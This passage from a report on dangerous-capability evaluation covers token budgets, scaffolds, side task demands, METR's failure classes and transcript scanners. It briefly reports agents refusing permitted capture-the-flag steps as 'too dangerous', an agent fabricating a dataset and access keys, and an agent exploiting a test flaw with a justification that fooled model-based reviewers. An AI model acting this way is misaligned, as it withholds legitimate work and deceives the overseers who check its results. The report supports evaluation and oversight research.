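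A single attempt with a large token budget is not very expensive. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first because attempts begin to succeed, then rises because more tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is economical, but an attacker who needs to break into only one valuable target may be willing to spend far more.

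Time limits can have the same effect as token limits. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write new tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. With 45 minutes per attempt, Kimi K3 scored 0.31, 0.06 and 0.18 on three sets of tasks. The researchers suspected that this was too little time, so they reran the agent with 180 minutes and changed nothing else. The set with the lowest score improved most, and a different set now scored highest. The agent had needed the extra time to try its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty.

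A time limit that is generous for one model can be tight for another. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GLM-5.3 Flash ran out of time in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none, so part of the gap between their scores may come from speed. Speed matters only if an attacker would face a similar deadline.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long attempt or divide them among several. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared these choices using Claude Sonnet 4 and 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while a single agent that received feedback and revised its work solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the independent attempts solved 78% and the single agent solved 93%. By 20,000 tokens, the single agent had reached at least 97.8%, while the independent attempts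 had levelled off well below 100%. Under the pass@k formula, the independent attempts would also have approached 100% if every task had a reasonable chance of success on each attempt, so some tasks must have been almost impossible to solve without feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues found that whether one long attempt or several short ones works better depends on the test and the total token budget. At their largest budgets, ten short attempts beat one long attempt on all five tests outside cybersecurity, by 28 points on HealthBench but only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, dividing the tokens helped only once the total reached 5 to 10 million, because below that each attempt was too short. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator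 who divides a small budget among many attempts could therefore underestimate the strongest models most.

*When Agents Slow Down* compares agents that continue a single attempt with agents that start afresh several times and keep their best result. The best result from ten times as many fresh starts should beat the best from the smaller number about ten times in eleven. By the largest budgets, every system's gain from continuing had fallen below that rate. A thorough test would therefore use several attempts, each long enough for the task.

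### Several weak settings at once

Published evaluations can combine many of these weaknesses. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared each paper's best model with the strongest one available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of model capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually estimated them. For 746 papers with a known date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

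Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied. Among papers with readable full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21% reported whether reasoning was switched on. An unreported setting may still have been a good one, so these figures don't measure how often the tests were weak, but readers usually can't tell which ones were. Even so, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

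To illustrate how weaknesses might add up, they start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades. Each one leaves a fraction G of the remaining score:

80.8% × G₁ × G₂ × … × G₉ = 80.8% × 0.123 = 9.9%

The first four fractions also reflect changes of model:

| Downgrade | Fraction kept | Change of model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
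| Model tier | 0.88 | Opus 4 to the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

The fraction for tools comes from two models running in the same scaffold, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing tools. Gringras and Salahshoor class it as an estimate, along with the remaining five fractions, which they interpolated from other published comparisons. They disclose these problems and present the calculation as an illustration.

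The scaffold fraction is consistent with results from a single model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, a ratio of 0.53. But the best scaffolds typically also use more computation and prompts written for the benchmark, so adding a separate fraction for prompting or budget would count part of the same loss twice. *LAGO* (2026) describes a similar overlap in published scores for one model on this benchmark, which range from 25% to 62% as both the scaffold and the context budget change.

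Multiplying the fractions also assumes that each downgrade reduces the score by the same proportion whatever the other settings are. The results from *Interaction Scaling* contradict this, since the better method at 1,000 tokens was the worse one at 5,000. The Naptime experiments test the assumption more directly because they varied the scaffold and the number of attempts separately. On the corrected memory-corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo kept 58% of its best score without the better scaffold, and 58% without the extra attempts. Multiplication predicts a score of 0.19 without either, which is below the actual score of 0.26. On the buffer-overflow tests, it predicts 0.14, which is above the actual score of 0.02.

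Gringras and Salahshoor also describe an alternative in which each setting puts a ceiling on the score and only the lowest ceiling matters. Multiplying the four fractions in the table would reduce 80.8% to 23%, while applying only the lowest would leave 43%. If losses multiply, improving any weak setting raises the score. But if the lowest ceiling decides the score, an evaluator could improve the prompt, then the tools, then the token budget, see no change each time, and wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit. Improving all the settings together and then weakening them one at a time avoids that mistake and measures the losses without assuming how they combine.

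## Skills a task demands but is not meant to measure

An agent in the training-bug task might have good tools and a generous budget, find the faulty line, and still report the wrong line number. If the file viewer doesn't show line numbers, the agent has to count, and it may write 211 when the fault is on line 214. Nothing in the set-up is broken, but the task requires counting as well as the debugging it was meant to measure, so a model that debugs well but counts badly scores zero.

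### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's ability from its behaviour on a particular test. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well by cheating, or fail from nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers usually guard against mistaking good performance for competence but seldom consider that a competent model may perform badly.

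Psychologists who study children routinely have to consider whether a child who fails a test has the ability it is meant to measure. The child may fail because they don't understand the question, can't remember several things at once or can't hold back a first response. Psychologists call these extra challenges "task demands", a term Hu and Frank (2024) use in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, long before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they know about words.

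Educational testing has a more exact name for this problem, construct-irrelevant difficulty, which Messick uses in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). A construct is the ability or trait a test is supposed to measure, and the difficulty is irrelevant when it comes from some other part of the task. His example is a test of subject knowledge that requires too much reading, so poor readers score too low. He used nearly the same phrase in *The Psychology of Educational Measurement* (1984). The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant easiness, occurs when clues or familiar material raise a score, as memorised fixes do in SWE-bench Verified.

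Messick was mainly concerned with difficulty that affects some test-takers more than others, because that makes a test unfair. In a dangerous-capability test, needing a skill the test isn't meant to measure would still matter even if it lowered every score equally, because it could keep a capable model's score below the threshold that triggers an alarm.

Removing a side demand doesn't necessarily make a test more lenient. In Hu and Frank's arithmetic example, larger numbers make the test harder in the way the tester intends, while word problems and pictures change the side demands even if the sums stay the same.

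### Why weaker models lose more

Hu and Frank tested whether side demands hide more ability in weaker models, as they seem to in younger children. They used 13 openly available base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts).

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers with access to these probabilities can check whether a model favours the right answer without asking it to write one. In one problem Hu and Frank used, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer. In the high-demand version, the model had to write its answer. In the low-demand version, they checked whether it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3.

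| Ability | High-demand version | Low-demand version | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning: continue a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning: resist a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | It tended to, but not significantly |
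| Word prediction: complete a passage | Ask which word comes next, then measure the right word's probability | Measure the word's probability directly after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar: recognise the correct sentence of a pair | Ask which sentence is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

For word prediction, they measured the gap as a difference in log probability. For the other three abilities, they used the difference in log odds:

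gap = ln[p_low / (1 − p_low)] − ln[p_high / (1 − p_high)]

Here p_low and p_high are the shares of correct answers in the low-demand and high-demand versions. If a model got 80% right in the low-demand version and 50% in the high-demand one, its odds of a correct answer would be 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the gap would be ln 4, or about 1.4. The gap varied widely between models. For the smallest Pythia model on reflective reasoning, it was infinite, presumably because the model never wrote a correct answer.

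Hu and Frank suggest that larger models have more resources for handling side demands, such as interpreting a question about language or keeping track of an intermediate result while processing other text. Their experiment shows the pattern but doesn't identify the mechanism. The pattern also has exceptions. The gap stayed roughly flat across the Pythia family and, in the grammar test, fairly flat across the OLMo family.

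Guessing could produce some of the same pattern. A model with no reasoning ability would score about 50% when choosing between two answers and might score 1% when writing its own, a gap of 4.6 in log-odds. A strong model that scored 90% and 80% would have a gap of only 0.8. The weak model's larger gap would come from lucky guesses rather than hidden ability. On reflective reasoning, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred other, unusual answers to both.

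This objection doesn't apply to the word-prediction test, which has no answer options, or to the grammar test, where both versions offer two choices. Those tests give better evidence that side demands hide ability, although the grammar result was barely statistically significant. Base models are trained to predict words, though, so word prediction is the least surprising ability for a question to miss.

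Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on analogical reasoning and word prediction at ten points during its training. Both abilities appeared earlier on the low-demand versions of the tests. When measured directly, word prediction soon levelled off at a high value, while the model's answers kept improving when it was explicitly asked to predict the word. Someone who relied on the explicit question alone would have thought the skill was still developing.

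A delay like this may make an early warning late even if a model gained the precursor skill in time, because passing a precursor task with heavy side demands also requires the side skills. If the pattern holds more widely, h will also be highest for models that have only just become capable, which are the most important ones to catch early. However, none of the 13 models resembles a current frontier system, and Hu and Frank could not test closed models because their method requires the underlying probabilities.

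### Demands that are trivial for people

Evaluators may overlook a task's side demands because they would meet them without noticing. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing competence. They warn that a demand trivial for people may not be trivial for a model, and illustrate this with a dispute about analogies.

Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or surpass average human performance on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet. In an alphabet that begins T, G, R, B, M, K, the string TGR would become TGM, and GRB would become GRK. Models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis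 and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting. The solver has to find B's position in an unfamiliar list and move two places along it, which the models could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet and move along it with a finger. Either difficulty with counting or a lack of analogical ability could explain the drop in scores, but a model without analogical ability should still fail when an interpreter does the counting. CyberSecEval 2 similarly required models to convert numbers into characters unaided, and Naptime later provided a Python tool that did the conversion for them.

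Comparisons between models and people are misleading when the two face different demands. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

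Evaluators can't easily list every demand in advance. Hu and Frank admit that they define task demands only informally. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports two language models' ratings of how much each benchmark question required various mental abilities. The ratings did not agree reliably for attention and inhibitory control, or for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both categories. Psychologists most often use these same kinds of demands, on attention, inhibition and memory, to explain why children fail.

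### The dog-counting dispute

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports early tests by ARC Evals, now called METR, for autonomous replication and adaptation. This means that an AI system can make money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and change its approach when a strategy fails. The researchers gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. These were precursor tasks, because the researchers were fairly confident that any system capable of autonomous replication would be able to do most or all of them.

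In one task, the agent had to count the dogs in an image file. Kinniment and colleagues expected a successful agent to find image-recognition software or pass the job to a person. All four agents failed. One refused to correct an invalid command. Another decided to train its own image-recognition model and made up a dataset and access keys for it. The third kept running a script that didn't work, and the fourth got stuck trying to build the software it needed from source code.

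A reader, surprised that GPT-4 had failed, tried the task with ChatGPT without a scaffold. The reader told ChatGPT that the image was on a server without a graphical display, ran the script it wrote, and passed back only the error messages. The script downloaded a ready-made recognition model and produced what the reader called reasonable dog counts.

A member of the ARC Evals team replied that the report did not claim that GPT-4 couldn't do the task. The team had sampled each agent only once, at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word. Some agents had solved the task or come close on other occasions. But the team member also argued that solving the pieces of a task is often very different from finishing it unaided. In earlier tests, people could step in to fix problems that seemed minor. Without that help, agents could get close to the end and then fail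 because of something very small.

The reader answered that the important question was whether any agent could do the task, given a reasonable number of tries and some help, while the report addressed whether one particular agent did it. A person and a model working together could also be dangerous, for instance if an engineer used a model to improve that same model.

The rerun was one informal conversation, possibly with a different version of the model, and the reader chose the prompt and judged the result. It still suggests that GPT-4 failed for some reason other than not knowing how to count dogs with software. The error messages alone can't explain the difference, because ARC Evals's scaffold also returned the output of each command. The reader's computer, the simpler conversation or chance may have helped.

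More recently, *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) showed that a model can describe the right step and still not carry it out. It had models design experiments in simulated versions of 52 real laboratory projects. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2 out of 100, while an expert approach taken from the laboratories' records averaged 97.8. The scoring is strict, since missing full credit on any core item reduces the whole run to zero, but Opus lost points even on decisions it had stated in full before the run.

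### When a side skill belongs to the target

The dispute is about whether the dog task should have measured the ability to recover from errors. Messick describes the same difficulty in educational testing and calls it "tricky and contentious". Skill at communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is relevant to a test of a broader mathematical ability that includes communication. Reading skill is also relevant if a test's only purpose is to predict how well someone will do a job that requires reading.

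In dangerous-capability tests, evaluators can usually use the threat model to decide whether a side skill is incidental. It is incidental if the person or system in the threat model could easily supply it. Otherwise it is part of the target capability, and a model that fails because it lacks the skill is less dangerous. How easily the skill can be supplied depends on the attacker's money, time and expertise, so a skill that is incidental under one threat model may be part of the target capability under another.

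| Side skill | Novice working with a model | Model acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an error message back to the model | Incidental: the person pastes it in | Incidental: the scaffold returns it |
| Carrying on after a setback | Incidental: the person asks it to continue | Usually incidental: a scaffold can send the same request |
| Working out why a step failed | Target | Target |
| Opening an account with an online service | Incidental | Target, unless it has human help |

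By this rule, at least one of the four dog-counting failures looks incidental, because the agent that refused might have needed only a short message telling it to correct its command. The agent that kept running a broken script is different, because Kinniment and colleagues include changing a failed strategy in their definition of autonomous replication. The invented dataset and keys also look like real failures of judgement. A human partner could have given a working copy to the agent stuck on installing software, but an agent acting alone would have had to find another way.

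Finishing a task unaided therefore matters for autonomous replication, as the team member said, but it matters less when a person is helping, as the reader said. Giving the model only one attempt weakens the evidence under either threat model. A replicating system would need only some of its copies to succeed, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that it might run thousands or millions of them.

Evaluators can remove a side skill from one task and still test it in another. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents often failed to create accounts with online services, which an agent would need to do to replicate without help. They supplied account details for most tasks so that this weakness would not hide the agents' other abilities, and left a few tasks in which the agents had to create accounts themselves.

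### Biology tests from 2025 and 2026

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark, provides a better-documented version of the dog-counting experiment. In one task, an agent writes a script for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA by a standard laboratory method. An automatic grader checks whether the script runs and uses the right materials, volumes and incubation steps. The agent can test the script in the manufacturer's simulator before submitting it.

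Liu and colleagues also had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write scripts for a real robot. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, gave it photographs of the robot's work surface and tried to run its scripts. When a script did not compile, the assistant returned the exact error message and asked for a revision. Most of these errors involved details of the robot's programming interface, such as the precise name for a particular brand of plate or the correct command for the gripper. The model consistently fixed them in one step. In all three experiments, the finished script ran without further errors, and sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA correctly.

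The model did better with the real robot than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas with the real robot the assistant kept trying each script until it compiled. If so, the model lacked the habit of testing a script before submitting it. A person who doesn't understand the code can supply that habit, because they can see that the robot won't start. A scaffold could also run the simulator automatically and return the errors.

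The comparison was not controlled, because the real robot was a different model from the simulated one and the person provided photographs and layout details as well as error messages. Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The experiment supports the view that exact plate names are an incidental difficulty, but it can't show how much they lowered the simulated scores.

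Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors, such as wrong indentation, in the human experts' scripts before scoring them, but the models had to submit code that ran. Every model they tested still outperformed the median expert, so this did not change the overall result. If the scores had been closer, the unequal treatment could have made the models look worse than people at a task both could do.

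*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) measured side demands more systematically. It asked models questions about scientific figures and tables, and either gave them the relevant image, gave them the whole paper, or made them find the paper themselves. Scores fell at each step. Frontier models were good at reading figures, and especially tables, when given the image, so a low score on the hardest version is weak evidence about that ability. If the threat model involves a human user who already has the paper, finding it is incidental. If the user doesn't know what to look for, the search is part of the help the model would have to provide.

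Tests on DNA sequences show that it isn't always obvious which version of a task is less demanding. Models generally did slightly better with the sequence in the prompt than in a file. But on some design tasks, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 did better with files when they had tools, probably because the sequences were often 3,000 or more letters long. Many of the operations were simple, but a single wrong letter could spoil the answer. Access to tools, probably for running code, raised scores substantially and narrowed the differences between models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for an earlier set of sequence questions both with and without a Python tool, which helps separate knowledge of sequences from the ability to copy them exactly.

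Reading images is harder to classify. A test of virology troubleshooting included laboratory photographs, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models could not process images. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI therefore tested every model on only the 101 questions that didn't need an image. This kept the comparison fair by leaving out questions that gpt-oss was bound to fail. Image reading is largely incidental, because an attacker could describe a photograph to the model or have a second model describe it. But a novice might leave out the detail that reveals what went wrong, and noticing that detail may be the expertise the attacker lacks.

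Practical laboratory knowledge is part of what a test should measure when the attacker is a novice. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to measure it, as described in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, altering several steps if a procedure came from a publication, and experts wrote three questions about errors in each. A novice can't look up the answers or supply the missing experience, so a model that fails because it lacks this knowledge would be less useful to them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI considers the virology test more informative than two broader biology benchmarks, partly because it targets this kind of knowledge.

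Tool use can also be part of what a test is meant to measure. In 2026, the research organisation RAND tested whether seven frontier agents could choose suitable biological software for a task, and examined how they worked with two such programs. RAND wanted to know whether agents could operate this software autonomously, so choosing it for them would have removed the ability being tested. If the concern were an attacker who already knows which program to use, the agent's ability to choose one would be incidental.

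The rule works less well when a task involves many side skills. Each may be easy to supply, but someone has to notice which one is missing, and a novice may not realise that a failed script needs only a different plate name. The robot's error message identified the fault, but few laboratory mistakes produce an error message. An evaluator who assumes that the attacker can fix every small fault may therefore credit the attacker with the expertise that the model was supposed to provide.

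## Sorting fixable failures from real ones

Suppose an agent fails three attempts at the training-bug task. In the first, a fault in the scaffold cuts off half the instructions. In the second, the agent checks every line of the log twice and runs out of tokens. In the third, it misunderstands how the data loading works. Under METR's scheme for sorting failures, the evaluator fixes the scaffold fault and counts the misunderstanding as a failure. The evaluator may treat the wasted tokens as either a problem to fix or a failure to count.

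### METR's three classes

METR calls a failure spurious if it is unrelated to underlying capability, if a bug fix or a small amount of training or scaffold work would remove it, and if the same fix would work on nearly any other set of tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix might not suit other tasks or might cause failures there.

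| Class | Two of METR's examples | What the evaluator does in the scored test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions. The agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left. | Repairs every case |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. It struggles to use information from earlier in the attempt. | Leaves the failure in the score |
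| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The browsing tool misreads certain websites, each of which needs its own special handling. | Repairs every case, or works on the problem beforehand and leaves what remains |

Similar mistakes can belong to different classes. Getting a sum wrong is a real failure if the agent had to do the arithmetic mentally, but a tradeoff if it could have written code instead. Not knowing today's date is a spurious failure because adding a line to every prompt would fix it, while not knowing a fact that matters for only one task is a real failure. If an agent always underestimates how many tokens it will need, the failure is spurious, but if it guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others, the failure is real.

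METR suggests some criteria for recognising a spurious habit. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it, and a model such as GPT-4 should be able to learn to identify it reliably. The habit should also appear repeatedly and cause errors that mostly go in the same direction.

METR's term "real" can be misleading because it also covers failures that better tools might prevent, if those tools would take a lot of work to design or build. An attacker with months to spare might build them. So a real failure is better evidence of missing capability than a spurious one, but it isn't proof.

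When METR published the scheme, it had not yet used the scheme for a full evaluation. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the classes are natural groups, or that failures in each class respond to repair as expected. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses.

### Repairing a failed attempt

METR's evaluators divide their tasks into a development set, which they can use to improve the agent, and a test set, which they keep for the final score. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that evaluators should remove all spurious failures on the development set before running the test set. They also try to fix real failures and tradeoffs on the development set with further training or a better scaffold. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types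 if new ones keep appearing.

Some spurious failures will still turn up on the test set. The evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the attempt as a success. METR allows all three, but they require different assumptions. Counting the attempt as a success is safe if the agent finished the work and failed only because of the layout. If the agent refused at the start, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded, so a rerun is better. Patching preserves the agent's earlier work, but whoever patches the mistake has seen what went wrong and may give away part of the answer.

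METR's *autonomy evals guide* suggests that a small, experienced team could reach this level of elicitation within a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures at test time may take a lot of work.

### GPT-4o's 152 failed attempts

METR tried the classes in a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o. An agent with a simple scaffold attempted 77 tasks ten times each, in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. Trained annotators read 152 of the failed attempts and identified the most important mistake in each. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious (51%), 68 as real (45%) and 6 as tradeoffs (4%).

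METR also sorted the mistakes by type. The most common was bad reasoning (43), followed by bad plans (25), submitting an answer too early (18), bad code (15) and misreading what a tool had returned (12). The other 39 belonged to 12 smaller categories. Even if every early submission and all 39 of the others were spurious, they would account for only 57 of the 78 spurious mistakes, so at least 21 must have been bad reasoning, bad plans, bad code or misreadings. Those look much more like a lack of ability than a crash or a refusal does.

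METR then checked whether it could repair one kind of mistake. It chose ten failed attempts, spread over five tasks, in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion its earlier reasoning did not support. METR rewound each attempt to that point, had the model propose several next actions, and continued with the first one that did not contain the mistake. Four of the ten then succeeded. Of the six that failed again, three got stuck repeating much the same action until they ran out of tokens. METR counts repetitive behaviour as a spurious failure, so further repairs might have fixed some of those three as well.

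Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rescue rate runs from 12% to 74%. Rewinding also gave the model another chance, so some of the four rescued attempts might have succeeded on a second try without help. A fairer comparison would restart the same attempts from the same points and accept the first action the model proposed.

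The experiment doesn't test the boundary between the classes either. To test it, evaluators would have to put equal effort into repairing both kinds of failure and see whether the spurious ones recovered more often. *EvalRx* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing and repairing models, has a suitable design. The system sets its hypothesis about the cause before attempting a repair, then compares results with and without the repair on held-out cases. It also counts what the repair made worse. A repair that helped on some tasks and did harm on others would suggest a tradeoff.

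### o1 and the one-hour threshold

Failures that look fixable can leave a model's capabilities uncertain, as METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini shows. METR found that neither model outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities. A few days of work on the agent had substantially improved o1-preview's performance.

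METR later tested an early version of o1 itself. It judged many of the failures potentially fixable, and again could not set an upper limit on the model's ability in the time it had. With the original scaffold, the agent did slightly worse than people who had one hour per task. After METR tailored the scaffold to o1, the agent did about as well as people who had two hours.

One hour is also the threshold in METR's example protocol, which treats models with a shorter horizon as low-risk. The protocol and the o1 test may measure human time somewhat differently. But if the two measures are roughly comparable, changing the scaffold moved o1 from below the threshold to above it, with no change to the model.

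The improvement supports METR's view that some of o1's failures were fixable. It doesn't show that METR labelled individual failures correctly, because a tailored scaffold can also help with failures that METR would class as real.

A METR researcher later cautioned against reading too much into the word "spurious", because the definition is broad and covers many problems that small changes to a scaffold would not solve. Based on experiments with earlier models, the researcher estimated that a small effort would fix about half of the spurious failures. For GPT-4o, that would be about 39 of the 152 failures, or one in four. The estimate is one person's impression. The rescue of four in ten attempts is consistent with it, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

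The other half still matters if the attacker can put in more than a small effort. According to the same researcher, better scaffolding had not led to groundbreaking advances, but outside scaffolds had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release. People who use a released model have more time to work on it than the evaluators did.

### Finding the cause in a transcript

To label a failure, someone has to find its cause, and one transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure based on practice at AISI, CAISI, METR and other groups. They recommend that evaluators read some transcripts themselves before automating anything, though they note that this step is tempting to rush or skip.

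Evaluators can choose transcripts at random, but Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking where faults are likely to appear, such as in attempts that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks on which the same model's scores vary widely, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one. Reviewers can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some.

Random samples easily miss uncommon faults. If a fault spoils 5% of failed attempts, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one example. The reviewer would have to read about 60 to raise that chance to 95%.

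Keyword searches cover every transcript, but only find what the reviewer thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low performance on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. When they read some low-scoring attempts, they found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found only a few cases. Models refused in many different ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words.

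The UK AI Security Institute had more success searching for set phrases in its study of 6,390 transcripts, where some models repeated stock refusals. Searches are most dependable for messages that the computer produces, such as "command not found", because their wording doesn't change.

Language models can search transcripts for faults that have no fixed wording. An evaluator writes a question, such as whether the agent declined a step it could have taken, and a model answers it for each transcript. The evaluator can also give the model a known solution and ask where the agent departed from it. Programs that search transcripts, whether with keywords or a model, are called scanners.

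Evaluators need to check a scanner against human labels before relying on it. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends a single annotator for objective questions, such as whether the agent wrote valid code. Subjective questions may need several annotators, because people disagree. Whether a mistake is spurious or real is often subjective.

Even a fairly accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 failed attempts contain a refusal. A scanner that catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 10% of the other attempts will flag 45 + 95 = 140, of which only 32% contain a refusal. An evaluator who has measured both rates can work out the true share:

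true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 50 in 1,000. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which 45 of the 140 flagged attempts are genuine cases, so a person still has to read them before changing any scores.

A model used to spot unsupported actions should be judged on both how often it catches them and how often it wrongly flags sound ones. In its GPT-4o evaluation, METR asked GPT-4 Turbo whether an agent's last action followed from its earlier reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo recognised the unsupported action in all 20 cases METR tried. But a model that objected to every action would also have scored 20 out of 20, so the result is little evidence of how often GPT-4 Turbo raises false alarms.

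An agent's explanations can also mislead a scanner. The forum post *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* reports that when an agent exploited a flaw in a test and gave a sophisticated justification, model-based reviewers often accepted the justification and flagged nothing. Similarly, if an agent blames a broken tool for its own mistake, a scanner might label the failure spurious. A person can check whether the tool really returned an error.

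### Tools for reading long transcripts

Tools released in 2025 and 2026 have sped up much of this work. Transluce's *analyzing long agent transcripts docent* introduces Docent, which looks for corrupted tasks and scaffold faults. On InterCode, it identified missing packages that agents had tried to use, the same kind of fault that Turtayev and colleagues had repaired.

AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, a free tool that can run scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI describes ready-made scanners for refusals, calls to unavailable tools, and signs of evaluation awareness. If a scanner flags a call to an unavailable tool, the evaluator may want to install the tool and rerun the task.

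Flags on separate messages don't show how a long attempt went wrong. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a package, built on Inspect Scout, that puts the whole attempt on one timeline. The timeline shows recorded events, token use, any helper agents' activity, and a language model's labels for each stage of the work. A reviewer can trace every label back to the part of the transcript it came from.

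Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on an AI research task in which the agents had generated almost 13 million tokens. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sign of sustained work on forming hypotheses, which the researchers consider arguably necessary for good science. An evaluator would still have to find out why. The model might be poor at forming hypotheses, or the instructions might have put too much weight on producing a manuscript. Rerunning the task with different instructions would help to distinguish these explanations.

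In model-based analysis, evaluators also choose the questions, the labels and the model that applies them, and a different choice might change the conclusion. Pilditch and colleagues warn that this threatens reproducibility. Transect therefore stores the task's context and the list of behaviours to look for in a reusable file. The ICML keynote abstract *From Scores to Process Evidence* describes a related precaution, in which experts settle the success criteria, milestones and scoring guide before any scanner runs.

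### Relabelling too many failures

Evaluators can also correct too much. METR warns that wrongly treating failures as spurious leads to an overestimate of capability. The size of the error depends on how many of the relabelled attempts would really have succeeded. Let S be the original success rate, f the share of failures classed as spurious, and r the share of those that would succeed after repair. Then

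corrected score = S + (1 − S) × f × r

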